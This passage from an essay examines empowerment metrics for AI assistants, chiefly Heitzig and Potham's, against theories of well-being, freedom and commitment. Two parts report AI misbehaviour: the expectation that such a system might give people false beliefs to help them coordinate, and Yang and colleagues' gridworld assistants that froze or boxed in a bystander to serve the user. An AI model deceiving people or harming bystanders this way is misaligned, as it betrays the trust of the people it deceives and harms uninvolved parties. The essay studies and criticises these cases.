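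Whether the man who counts grass has a reasonable preference depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means well-informed, his preference is reasonable, since he knows what he could achieve in mathematics, and the measure favours a theory of idealized desires. If it means wanting things worth having, his preference probably isn't reasonable, and the measure favours an objective list. A hedonist would ask whether he will enjoy the counting. We could admit every preference that is reasonable on any of these views, but the more preferences we admit, the fewer option sets effective freedom can rank.

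Preferences common in a population are much easier to measure, but weighting Ana's options by them applies a desire theory to her using mostly other people's desires. Averaging over millions of people does not make this neutral. The grass-counter's option would receive almost no weight, because almost nobody shares his aim. Where many people have adapted to the same hardship, their adapted preferences would look normal.

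A New York Review of Books review of Sen's *Rationality and Freedom* describes such a contrast in how people judge their own health. Life expectancy in the Indian state of Kerala was 67.5 years for men and 73 for women, compared with about 56 for India as a whole, yet people in Kerala complained most of illness. Bihar and Uttar Pradesh had very low life expectancy and remarkably few complaints. These are reports of health rather than preferences, but people who regard poor health as normal may also want treatment less. An assistant relying on a survey of what they want would then undervalue a new clinic.

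### Learning the probabilities

The equal sum in Heitzig and Potham's metric is closely related to Arrow's measure. When Ana's outcomes are certain and each is its own goal, the sum counts the goals she can attain. Dividing this count by the number of possible goals gives the probability that she can attain her actual goal if every goal is equally likely. That probability is Arrow's measure when her goal has a value of 1 and everything else has a value of 0. So although the system doesn't estimate what her actual goals are, in cases like this it ranks option sets as it would if it assigned every goal equal probability.

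Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the equal sum with an expected value over learned probabilities, which would make those beliefs explicit. As the system became more certain of one goal, the measure would approach indirect utility, and options that didn't serve that goal would lose their value. They describe this as a middle ground between their approach and *assistance games*, in which an AI system starts out uncertain what a person wants and learns by interacting with her. Designers could place the system anywhere between a purely empowering agent and a "pure assistant" by setting how fast it learns and unlearns.

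Suppose Ana's messages lead the assistant to give music a 90% probability of being her goal, but its designers make it mix that estimate with equal probabilities for all twelve possible goals so that it does not become too sure. If the equal probabilities get 40% of the weight, music's probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1/12, or about 57%, and the assistant pays the deposit. If they get 50%, music's probability is about 49%, and the assistant keeps the savings. Designers might regard this weight as a technical precaution, but it determines how much Ana's own wishes count.

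Learned probabilities also don't measure how bad it is to miss one's goal. At a 60% probability for music, the all-or-nothing values favour the college by 0.6 to 0.4. If we value options by rank instead, and music is equally likely to take any other place when it isn't first, the alternatives score higher, by 11.4 to 9.6, because getting a second choice instead of a first loses only one point out of twelve. A desire theorist would want to know how much more Ana wants music than her next choice, and a hedonist how much more she would enjoy it.

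Heitzig and Potham also warn that people's goals change, and that behaviour may not reveal them. For example, the two women who stay at home act the same way, so an assistant that watches them can't tell which of them would go out if it were safe. It might conclude that neither wants to, and stop treating the husband's threat as a loss. An equal sum over goals would give the assistant a reason to remove the threat for both women, but an equally strong reason to secure for them something that neither would ever want.

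## Whether a particular person can reach an option

Ana's assistant counted eleven jobs and courses because nobody would stop Ana from taking any of them. Suppose one is a nursing course in a city where she couldn't pay the rent. The course is *formally available* to her because no law, rule or person forbids her to take it, but it isn't *effectively available* because she couldn't take it with the means, knowledge and abilities she has.

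Ten of the eleven would have to be ruled out before the music college tied, so the distinction between formal and effective counts may not change what the assistant does tonight, though it could easily change what it does next month. The assistant could raise a formal count by winning Ana places on courses all over the country. To raise an effective count, it would have to make sure she could get there, pay the rent and keep up with the work.

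### What turns resources into opportunities

Economists often describe a person's opportunities by the goods she can afford. Sen objects that people can do different things with the same goods. A person with a disability may be unable to ride a bicycle that someone else could. A pregnant woman or someone with a fast metabolism needs more food than other people to be equally well nourished. Adam Smith noticed that appearing in public without shame takes better clothes in some societies than in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* calls the conditions that determine what someone can do with her resources *conversion factors*, and divides them into personal, sociopolitical and environmental ones. For Ana, these might be how quickly she reads, whether the hospital promotes women, and whether snow closes the road in winter.

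The differences can be large for whole countries. In 1984, according to Sen, income per head was $2,340 in South Africa, $360 in Sri Lanka and $310 in China, but life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa, 70 in Sri Lanka and 69 in China. He gives much of the credit to public provision of food and health care in the two poorer countries. Life expectancy measures how long people live, but Sen uses it as evidence of what they could do because nearly everyone takes the chance to live longer. The inference works only for things that nearly everyone wants, since a country may have few monks even if anyone there can become one.

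Sen also argues that neither happiness nor satisfied desire shows what a person can do. A man who has come to terms with a disability may be content but still unable to get around. Hedonists and desire theorists can agree that he lacks this ability and still deny that the lack makes his life worse. Their disagreement with Sen affects the measure itself when designers choose which abilities to track. If they include mobility, nutrition and literacy but leave out whistling, the result is close to an objective list.

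### Lacking the means and lacking the freedom

Sen discusses the economist Frank Knight's view that it is "a clear misuse of words" to say that someone who can't afford a thing lacks the freedom to buy it. Knight thought she lacks the *power* to buy it. But he also held that freedom to act is meaningless without the means to act, so he and Sen may disagree more about words than about what matters. Heitzig and Potham call their metric a measure of power, so Knight's objection hardly applies to it.

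Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, argues that freedom requires ability. On what he calls the Constraint View, Ana is free to do something if nobody would stop her from doing it. But nobody would stop her from doing impossible things, such as jumping to the moon, so this view can give everyone infinitely many freedoms. Schmidt defends the Ability View, on which she is free to do only what she is able to do. He adds that the usual reasons for wanting options apply only to options we could take. If Ana loses interest in music, she can't fall back on a course she can't afford, or learn anything by trying it.

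This last argument doesn't depend on a theory of well-being. If Ana can't reach an option, she can't enjoy it, satisfy her desire to take it or learn from it. Hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists therefore all have reason to count the options she can actually reach rather than those formally open to her, even if they disagree about what counts as being able to reach one.

The Constraint View does capture a difference between being locked in a room and being a slow runner. Schmidt keeps this difference by calling a person *unfree* to do something, rather than merely unable, only if somebody could foreseeably bring about a better distribution of freedom in which she could do it. A boy trapped in a cave is unfree to leave if passers-by know they could release him by stepping on a button, even though none of them trapped him. Ana isn't unfree to live in a golden castle, because building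 one for her would take too many options away from other people. This distinction helps to decide what people owe each other, but it is less useful to an assistant that has to work out which options Ana can reach.

### Money, knowledge, fear, pain and unwillingness

Whether Ana can afford the nursing course depends partly on which sacrifices we consider too great. She might be able to pay the rent by selling her grandmother's piano or going without heating, and with enough sacrifice she could afford a great deal. To say which sacrifices are too great, we would have to decide how much warmth and pianos matter. Schmidt, like Carter, avoids this by counting combinations of options. If a product's price rises by £100,000, someone with enough money is still free to buy it, but she can no longer buy it and keep the £100,000. Similarly, Ana can reach nursing without heating but not nursing with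 heating. Whether she can reach each combination is then a matter of fact, and we need a theory of well-being only to judge how good each one is. A plain count leaves out that judgment, so it would count nursing without heating as much as any other combination.

Knowledge is a more difficult case, because Ana might be capable of doing an apprenticeship she has never heard of. Schmidt imagines Dave, who is locked in a cell with a keypad and has one chance in ten million of guessing the code. Dave can press the right keys, but Schmidt denies that he is able to leave, because that would require a course of action that would probably work and that Dave would be likely enough to find and carry through. If someone gives him the code, he becomes able to leave, although the door hasn't changed.

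Schmidt accepts that there is no sharp line for how likely an option must be to count as reachable, and suggests weighting options by their probability where we can. None of this requires a theory of well-being, as long as Ana only has to know that the apprenticeship exists. But she might know it exists and have no idea what the life is like, as the monk has no conception of gardening. If her idealized desires determine what is good for her, she may need to understand the life before she can choose it for the right reasons. For a hedonist, it would be enough that she got there by luck and enjoyed it.

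Suppose next that Ana is terrified of heights, and one of her eleven options is a roofing apprenticeship. Schmidt begins with the idea that a person can do something if she would probably succeed if she tried. But some people can't try, such as someone he imagines with a device in her brain that stops her from forming an intention. He therefore also requires that the person be able to try. He admits that this explains ability partly in terms of ability, so it doesn't settle whether Ana is unable to climb the ladder or is able to but very much doesn't want to.

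To decide whether Ana can climb the ladder despite her terror of heights, we could ask whether she would do it for a million pounds, which measures her fear against her other desires. We could ask how much terror she would feel, as a hedonist might. Or we could ask whether her fear is a disorder. Most people would call a terror of heights a disability, but not a monk's horror at breaking his vows, even though the horror may constrain him just as reliably. We seem to treat them differently because we think people ought to be able to climb ladders, which is a judgment about which abilities matter.

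*Pain* raises the same difficulty in a case where Ana is clearly able to act. She could take a warehouse job, but an old back injury would make every shift very painful. On what Schmidt calls the Ineligibility View, a bad enough option doesn't count as open. He objects that the cut-off would have to come either from the person's preferences or from an objective account of value, and that it would change with the alternatives. A job too painful to consider when Ana has ten good alternatives might be her best option if the only others were two worse jobs.

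A limit on how much suffering a reachable option can involve would set the cut-off by a hedonist's standard, and it might exclude the Channel swim that Elif has wanted since childhood. A limit based on what people are willing to bear would include the swim, but it would count more options as reachable for someone who has got used to pain than for someone who hasn't. Counting combinations of options helps here too, since Ana can have the warehouse job but can't have both the job and an evening without pain.

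Finally, suppose Ana is a vegetarian and one of the jobs is in a slaughterhouse. She could start on Monday, but she never would. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit 2001) gives a good reason to count the job as reachable anyway. Pettit argues that someone is free to choose between A and B only if she would get A if she preferred A and B if she preferred B. Otherwise, like Berlin's slave, a prisoner could make herself free by coming to prefer prison. Ana's unwillingness therefore doesn't affect whether she can reach the job, though on a desire theory it does affect what reaching it is worth. Effective empowerment, which depends on what people actually do, would give the slaughterhouse no weight if Ana were certain to avoid it.

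### How a model of behaviour sets the standard

An AI system that watched Ana would see her avoid both the ladder and the slaughterhouse. Heitzig and Potham's system models how she would act *if* she had each possible goal, rather than relying on her actual choices. The model allows for habit and error, and in their 2025 paper they accordingly describe a person's power as limited by her information, her cognitive abilities and other people's behaviour.

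Ana's unwillingness to work in a slaughterhouse doesn't lower her score, because the model assumes she has the goal of working there. In the simplest version, the pain of the warehouse job doesn't lower it either, because the model treats her as caring only about reaching the goal. A hedonist will object that the warehouse job then counts as much as a comfortable office job.

The system has more trouble predicting whether Ana can climb the ladder. It could model her with a roofer's goal and her present fear, or it could use its data on people who want to be roofers. Those people mostly don't mind heights, so a model fitted to their behaviour would greatly overestimate her chances. Schmidt guards against a related mistake by asking what would happen if this person tried, rather than how often people who try succeed. That success rate may be misleading, since someone's decision to try is evidence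 that she can succeed.

### How many options a fallible chooser can use

The model also limits how many options the system will offer. Heitzig and Potham consider someone who makes a single choice among k options, each of which leads for certain to a different outcome. Each outcome is one possible goal. She values the outcome she wants at 1 and all the others at 0, and she picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value). If β is 0, she picks at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably she gets what she wants. Her chance of picking the right option is

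C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

This is the same for every goal, so her power is

I = log₂ (k × C^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂ (e^β + k − 1)

An extra option raises the first term, because she could attain one more goal. It also increases the amount subtracted at the end, because there is one more wrong option to pick. The two effects balance when

1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1)

which gives

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

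With β = 3 and ζ = 2, e^β is about 20.09, so the best number is about 19:

| Options offered | Chance of getting the one she wants | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 11 | 67% | 2.29 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 40 | 34% | 2.21 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

A more reliable person gets a longer menu but is hardly more likely to get what she wants. If β rises to 4, the best number of options rises to about 54, and she still succeeds only about half the time. In general, her chance of success at the best menu size is slightly above (ζ − 1)/ζ, so the designers' choice of ζ largely determines how often people end up with the wrong thing. With ζ = 3 and β = 3, the system would offer nine or ten options and she would succeed about 70% of the time.

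The derivation assumes that a person chooses only once, that her reliability doesn't fall as the menu grows, and that a mistake is equally likely to land on any of the other options. It also assumes that she is equally competent at all goals, which is rarely true. Suppose Ana has eleven options with β = 3. Adding a twelfth that she would handle equally well raises her power from 2.29 to 2.32 bits. But if she would choose at random when she wanted the twelfth, her power falls to 2.20 bits, because the new option adds almost nothing she can attain and she would still sometimes pick it by mistake when she wanted another. Whether an option counts as helping her therefore depends on which of her abilities the model estimates correctly. Designers who estimated β from how well she fills in forms would probably overestimate her prospects as a roofer.

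The system can also make options easier to reach without changing their number. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who gives the wrong order or confirmation 10% of the time and who discounts each step of delay by 1%. If the system obeys at once, her capability for the goal she wants is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, her capability rises to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly, because it adds delay and more chances to make a mistake.

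### Options that depend on other people

Suppose the nursing course has one place left. Ana and Ben could each take it, but not both. Heitzig and Potham allow for such conflicts by averaging over the goals that other people might have. If Ben is equally likely to want any of twelve outcomes, and a coin toss decides when both apply, Ana's chance of getting the place is 11/12 + 1/24, or about 96%. But if half of all school-leavers want to be nurses, her chance against Ben is only 75%. Treating all goals as equally likely therefore makes popular options look easier to reach than they are. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could measure what a group can attain together, but their metric combines individual scores.

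Several people can also block an option jointly. Schmidt describes a case from Matthew Braham in which someone can act only if at least two of three others stay out of the way, and all three are in the way. If only one of them moves, the person still can't act. If each of the three had an assistant that checked whether its own user was reducing anyone's options, all three assistants would find that their users made no difference.

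Other options last only as long as somebody powerful is kind. Pettit argues that these don't amount to freedom, for much the same reason that the contented prisoner isn't free. A servant doesn't free herself by learning to flatter her master into giving her more options. This matters for Heitzig and Potham's metric because the system calculates what Ana can attain given its own future behaviour, so an outcome she could reach only with its help counts in full.

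They do offer two partial remedies for dependence on the system. The system has a reason to commit in advance to how it will respond, since people can plan better when they know this, and designers could make it allow for the chance that it will break down or become corrupted. A hedonist may see nothing wrong with dependence that never causes harm or worry, while a list theorist who values independence will want those remedies even if the system is perfectly reliable.

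Heitzig and Potham also expect that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would lead them to coordinate badly. Everyone could then reach more goals while knowing less. A hedonist could accept this if it made people's lives more pleasant, but it would be harder to accept for a list theorist who counts deception as bad in itself.

Raising one person's options can also lower another's. Yang and colleagues studied this on boards of five squares by five, with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander were programs that planned a route to a goal square, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. For each of four levels of assistant ability, Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts. They trained assistants under two objectives, neither of which included the bystander, and compared the bystander's empowerment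 with what it was when the assistant moved at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which it was lower with the trained assistant:

| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

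By their definition, any reduction counts, however small. An assistant that affected the bystander only by chance would therefore reduce its empowerment in about half the layouts, so the rates between 43% and 61% are weak evidence of systematic harm, while the 96% rate is much stronger evidence. Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user, probably because the bystander's movements interfered with the assistants' plans. Assistants that raised the user's empowerment had less reason to do this, since their calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random. The two objectives differed significantly only when the assistant could move any box.

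The harm took other forms too. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal square. Another left the bystander shut in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment only three moves ahead and assumed that everyone would move at random after the first move. They therefore measured how much the bystander's next move could affect where it ended up, not whether it could reach its goal.

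Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 new layouts, a far higher rate than in the first experiment, so the frequency depends on how researchers design the boards. In those 106 layouts, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached its goals more often, but the user did so less often. The researchers gave the two equal weight and note that there is no ground truth about whom to favour. Even if the weights were settled, the sum would not measure how much the missed goals mattered to the user.

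## When fewer options are better: flexibility and commitment

People sometimes get rid of options they could easily reach. Freya is trying to eat better, so at breakfast she books lunch at a restaurant that doesn't serve burgers. She deliberately leaves herself with fewer dishes to choose from and less empowerment at lunchtime. To work out whether she gains, we have to look at both her first choice, of an option set, and her later choice of an option from it.

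### Wanting to keep options open

Someone choosing a set today may not know what she will want tomorrow. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, made three assumptions about how such a person ranks non-empty sets of options:

- *Order*: she can compare any two sets, and her comparisons are transitive.
- *Preference for flexibility*: a larger set is never worse. If A contains everything in B, then A ≽ B.
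- *Redundancy*: if adding B to A gains her nothing, it still gains her nothing when she has other options too. If A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C for every set C.

Redundancy makes sense if the person cares only about what she will end up choosing. Suppose adding carpentry to nursing gains Ana nothing, because she expects to like nursing at least as much as carpentry whatever happens. Then adding carpentry still gains her nothing when she can also choose music.

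Kreps proved that anyone who satisfies these assumptions ranks sets as if she were using the formula

V(A) = Σ max U(x, s)

with one term for each taste s that she might have later. U(x, s) is the value of option x under taste s, and each maximum is over the options in A. A likelier taste can simply have larger values, so the formula does without the explicit probabilities in Arrow's measure.

The assumptions don't mention future tastes, but we can infer them from how a person ranks sets of options, as Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) explain in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*. If she ranks a menu of two dishes above each dish on its own, she can't already know which one she will want.

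Dekel and colleagues also point out that counting satisfies Kreps's assumptions, so someone who always prefers the longer menu behaves like a person who is unsure of her tastes. But very different tastes can produce the same count. Suppose nursing, carpentry and music are the only options, and compare two ways of valuing them:

| Later taste | All-or-nothing values (nursing, carpentry, music) | Graded values (nursing, carpentry, music) |
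|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Second | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

On the all-or-nothing values, sets of one, two and three options score 1, 2 and 3. On the graded values, they score 6, 8 and 9. Larger sets score higher in both cases, although a person who misses her favourite loses everything in the first and often just a third of its value in the second. So someone who defends counting options as a way to keep Ana flexible still has to explain how much that flexibility is worth to her.

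Dekel and colleagues removed this ambiguity by including lotteries in the menus. Suppose Ana can already choose nursing or a coin toss between carpentry and music. Adding a coin toss between nursing and carpentry is useless to her on the all-or-nothing values. On the graded values, she would want it under the second taste, where it is worth 2.5 and her other options are each worth 2. Her rankings of menus like these reveal a single set of possible tastes, as long as she will judge lotteries by their expected value when she chooses.

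They also dropped the assumption that a larger set is never worse. In their more general formula, some tastes add to the value of a set and others subtract from it:

V(A) = Σ max U(x, s) − Σ max W(x, t)

The person wants the chance to satisfy the tastes s, and would rather not have the chance to indulge the tastes t.

### Wanting to remove temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, developed a model with one taste of each kind. In their model, Freya gives each dish two values. Its *commitment utility*, u, is how good she thinks it would be as the only dish on the menu. Its *temptation utility*, v, is how strongly it would tempt her at lunch. The value of a menu is

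U(A) = max (u + v) − max v

At lunch she picks the dish with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between her judgment and her cravings. She also pays a cost of self-control, equal to the v of the most tempting dish minus the v of the dish she eats. Suppose salad has u = 4 and v = 0, fish has u = 2 and v = 1, and a burger has u = 1 and v = 4:

| Menu | What Freya eats | Cost of self-control | Value of the menu | Number of options |
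|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | salad | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Salad, fish | salad | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 |
| Salad, burger | burger | 0 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 2 |
| Salad, fish, burger | burger | 0 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 |

She resists the fish, but having it on the menu makes her lunch a little worse. She gives in to the burger, so a menu that includes it is worth no more to her than a burger alone.

Gul and Pesendorfer derived the formula from four axioms. Three are standard conditions on ranking sets of lotteries: the ranking is complete and transitive, it has no sudden jumps, and mixing two sets with the same third set preserves their order. The fourth is *set betweenness*:

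if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

A combination of two menus is never better than the better menu or worse than the worse one. The reasoning is that a dish Freya doesn't eat can't help her, and only the most tempting dish can hurt her. For example, salad and fish together are worth 3, between 4 for salad alone and 2 for fish alone.

Set betweenness rules out a preference for flexibility, such as ranking salad and fish together above either alone in order to keep one's options open. It also rules out some kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer mention that temptations might add up, making a long dessert list worse than either half of it.

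The economist Robert Strotz suggested in 1955 that people restrict themselves because their preferences change. On his account, at breakfast Freya wants salad for lunch, but by lunchtime she prefers fish and will eat it if it is on the menu. A menu with both is therefore worth only 2 to her at breakfast. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives the same answer when temptation is strong enough. Doubling every v, for example, makes salad with fish worth 4 − 2 = 2. When temptation is weaker, Strotz's account gives Freya a reason to avoid only the dishes she would eat, while Gul and Pesendorfer's also gives her a reason to avoid tempting dishes she would turn down.

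An option-counting objective would give Freya all three dishes, which is as bad a menu as any in the table. Her empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, compared with 0 bits for salad alone. Her effective empowerment would be zero on every menu because her choice from each is predictable. An assistant with that objective would therefore have no reason to keep burgers away from her.

Heitzig and Potham's metric could do slightly better if its model of behaviour included temptation. Suppose each dish is its own goal and ζ = 2. If Freya would eat the burger even when she wanted the salad, the menu of salad and burger would score 0 bits, the same as salad alone. But the menu of salad and fish would score 1 bit, the highest of the four, because she could reliably get either dish. The metric accounts for mistakes, but Freya makes none when she resists the fish, and the metric ignores the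 effort this takes.

### How often people restrict themselves

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a bank in the Philippines to find out whether people would choose a restriction that had no other benefit. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, and the bank offered a new savings account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Except in emergencies, clients couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or a balance they had set. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. Even so, 202 people (28.4%) opened one, and 167 of them also paid for a money box that only the bank could unlock.

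After a year, savings had grown by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in a control group. The difference was about 81% of the clients' starting savings, but it was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Half of the new accounts still held just the opening deposit. The bank had also visited a third group to encourage saving without offering the account, and average savings growth in the offer group wasn't significantly higher than in that group. But people in the offer group were 5.6 percentage points more likely than those in the third group to have increased their savings at all. Ashraf and colleagues also considered whether some clients wanted to protect their money from relatives instead of from themselves.

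Choosing a savings account doesn't reveal whether someone expects to give in to temptation or expects to resist it but dislikes the effort. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, separated these motives in a laboratory. For about 45 minutes, 120 people watched a number that changed every second and earned $2 each time they correctly reported it at one of five surprise prompts. The temptation was to read a strange true story by someone else in the room, which meant giving up the pay for one prompt. Beforehand, participants ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a choice during the task.

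Of the 120 participants, 43 ranked no access first, the free choice second and certain access last, as Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts for someone who expects to resist temptation with effort. Only three ranked no access first and the other two equal, as people would if they were sure they would give in. Another 41 put the free choice first, as someone who wanted flexibility would. When Toussaert reclassified participants by whether they would give up a little money or time for the arrangement they had ranked higher, the group of 43 fell to 28 and the group wanting flexibility roughly halved. An assistant that always added options would therefore have suited some participants and gone against the preferences of others.

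Toussaert assigned the arrangements partly by lottery, so some people who wanted no access still faced the choice. Of the 27 who had shown the pattern of costly self-control and got the free choice, only one read the story. Resisting may have taken effort. Among all participants, 52% of those without access answered every prompt correctly, compared with 32% of those with the free choice. This gap was only marginally significant after Toussaert controlled for differences in who got which arrangement.

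Few people pay much to restrict themselves. *Temptation* (Lipman and Pesendorfer, 2011) describes an experiment by Marco Casari in which 65% of participants took $100 over a later $110 when the payments were close, but preferred to wait when both were far off. When Casari offered these people a way to commit to the larger payment, 61.5% took it if it was free and 17.9% if it cost $2. In a review of 21 commitment savings products by J-PAL (2021), a research centre that studies anti-poverty programmes, more than 20% of people opened an account in every case. But Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, points out that there is very little commitment in ordinary life. His explanation is that its perceived benefits are often smaller than its drawbacks.

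Some of the demand for commitment may also be a mistake. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a given number of times in four weeks. The conditional payment's only advantage is as a motive to go. Yet 64% chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16. Members were then offered $80 for going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% chose that. About half of those who signed up to exercise more also signed up to exercise less.

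It seems unlikely that so many people were struggling with both temptations. Carrera and colleagues suggest that some misjudged what the contracts were worth or felt they ought to say yes. When the researchers told members about their past attendance and warned them that people tend to overestimate future visits, fewer took up the contracts to exercise more. They estimate that those who did sign up lost about $8 to $19 each on average, depending on the target. A person's decision to restrict herself is therefore weak evidence that the restriction is good for her, even by her own standards.

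### Balancing the two motives

Uncertainty makes commitment less attractive, because a promise to go to the gym also binds on days when you have flu. Carrera and colleagues consider someone who expects to undervalue the later benefits of going by a fifth when the time comes. Assuming that the effort of going is equally likely to take any value up to some maximum, they calculate that she shouldn't want any commitment contract if the effort would outweigh the full benefit on at least 20% of occasions.

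Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment Vs. Flexibility*, combine the models of Kreps and of Gul and Pesendorfer. A person deciding how much to save has a reason to keep her options open, because she expects to learn more about her needs, and a reason to close some off, because she expects to be tempted to overspend. Amador and colleagues look for the best set of plans to leave open to her and find that, under certain conditions, it requires her to save a minimum amount and lets her save more.

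A small example shows why a minimum can work better than either complete freedom or a fixed rule. Suppose Freya saves £100 in an ordinary month without difficulty. In a month when her boiler breaks, it would be best to save £50, but once she starts spending she saves nothing. The values in this table are her own judgments before the month begins:

| Amount saved | Ordinary month | Month with a repair |
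|---|---|---|
| £100 | 10 | 0 |
| £50 | 6 | 8 |
| Nothing | 2 | 4 |

If the two kinds of month are equally likely, complete freedom is worth (10 + 4)/2 = 7 to her. A rule that she must save exactly £100 is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5. A minimum of £50 is worth (10 + 8)/2 = 9, because she still saves £100 in ordinary months and can pay for the repair without spending everything.

The best set here has two options, but its value depends on which two. If we removed the £50 option instead of the option to save nothing, Freya would still have two options, but they would be worth only 7, because she would still save nothing in a month with a repair. An assistant has to know what she is likely to need and where she is likely to slip to choose the right option to remove, and a goal-agnostic assistant does not try to find out what she wants.

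### Which preference speaks for Freya's good

Both of Freya's examples take her earlier judgment as the standard, which is a substantial assumption. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that on Strotz's account, a person is clearly better off only if all her "selves" are better off. Removing the burger isn't a clear gain on that account, because Freya at lunchtime loses what she wants. In Gul and Pesendorfer's own model, her preferences don't change between breakfast and lunch, so removing the burger makes her unambiguously better off. When a temptation is irresistible, the two accounts predict the same behaviour, so an assistant can't tell which is right by watching Freya eat a burger. Yet whether it should have hidden the menu depends on which is right.

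A *hedonist* counts the strain of resisting temptation as bad for Freya. If she eats the same salad either way and turning down the fish is unpleasant, she is better off with salad alone. But a hedonist gives no special authority to what she thinks at breakfast. If eating the burger would bring her more pleasure over her whole life than eating the salad, even counting any regret and ill health, the hedonist wants it on the menu. A hedonist would also need more evidence than Toussaert's results, since a lower score on a dull task shows that people were distracted, not how bad they felt.

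A *desire theorist* has to choose between Freya's desire at breakfast and her desire at lunch. Parfit's preferred version, which looks at what a person wants for her life as a whole, supports the breakfast desire if eating well is part of some larger aim of hers. Idealizing her desires may not settle the choice, because she may appreciate the facts about her health better at breakfast and what it is like to be hungry better at lunch. A desire theorist can still explain why the fish matters even though she never eats it. She wants to have lunch without having to resist anything, and having fish on the menu prevents that.

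An *objective-list theorist* may include self-command on the list. Turning down the fish would be a small achievement, whereas eating salad because there is nothing else would not. This theorist could therefore rank salad with fish above salad alone, reversing the hedonist's ranking even though one menu contains everything on the other. Adding the burger would not bring the same benefit, because Freya would give in to it and show no self-command at lunch. But someone might say that she had already shown plenty of self-command at breakfast, when she booked the restaurant.

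### Is commitment just one more option?

Someone who favours counting could reply that being able to commit is an option too, and that a proper count would include it. Freya's three dishes allow seven different menus, each with at least one dish. If she can choose any of the seven at breakfast, she can have the menu worth 4. If the only restaurant serves all three dishes, she has to take a menu worth 1. Having more menus to choose from at breakfast benefits her because it lets her limit her options at lunch.

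This is a good reply for people who know their own weaknesses. But Laibson (2018) notes that people who don't foresee their self-control problems prefer freedom, other things equal, so they wouldn't use the option to commit. Others would use it badly. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which low-income savers chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for breaking it, and 55% defaulted and lost money. They may have defaulted because the penalties they chose were too small to keep them to the plan. Being able to commit to the burger would also add as much to Freya's count as being able to commit to the salad.

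The assistant also has to decide when to count Freya's options. Her booking helps her only if it still holds at lunchtime, but an assistant that counts her options at lunchtime has a reason to find somewhere that will deliver a burger. An assistant that counted them only at breakfast would respect the booking, but its designers would have sided with her earlier desire against her later one, and desire theorists disagree about which should take priority.

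Counting options over a longer period works better for savings. Suppose Ana would spend her savings over the summer if she could. Locking them away would remove some of her options now but leave her with eleven jobs and courses to choose from in the autumn, so an assistant that gave enough weight to later options would favour the lock. It would have the same reason to favour a lock that kept her from paying the music college's deposit, even if she had wanted to be a musician for years and had never been tempted by anything else.

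## Whether the theories of well-being agree that more options are better

Someone who favours counting could treat people who want to restrict themselves as exceptions. For everyone else, there is an argument that hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists should all want people to have more options:

- *Outcomes*: whatever is good for a person is some outcome.
- *Odds*: the more outcomes she can reach, the likelier it is that a good one is among them.
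- *Choice*: if a good outcome is among them, she will tend to choose it.
- *Harmlessness*: the extra options do her no harm.
- *Conclusion*: every theory therefore favours giving her more options.

This is the best argument that counting reachable outcomes is neutral among theories of well-being, because it is meant to give supporters of each theory their own reason to accept the count. A hedonist can take a "good" outcome to mean a pleasant one, a desire theorist one that is wanted, and an objective list theorist one that contains the things on the list.

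All three theories are compatible with *Outcomes* if an outcome is a whole life, described in enough detail. A hedonist needs the description to include how the life feels, and a desire theorist needs it to include facts the person may never learn, such as whether her friends deceive her. An AI system that records only where Ana works and what she earns leaves out both kinds of information.

*Odds* is harder to accept. Suppose each of Ana's options has a 10% chance of being good for her, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k options is good is

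1 − 0.9ᵏ

The chance that at least one option is good for her is 10% with one option and about 69% with eleven. But if the music college has an 80% chance of being good for her, it offers better odds than the eleven. And if the eleven are so alike that they are either all good or all bad, the chance that any of them is good is still only 10%. When two option sets have nothing in common, the larger one is sure to offer better odds only if the options are equally promising and don't tend to fail together. This resembles the assumption of equal probabilities that turned Arrow's measure into a count.

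The odds that a larger set of options includes a good one also depend on the theory of well-being. If Ana would be lonely anywhere far from home, eleven jobs in distant cities may all be bad for her according to hedonism. On a desire theory, each job still has a separate chance of being good for her, because it may be something she wants to do.

### Replacing one good option with two poor ones

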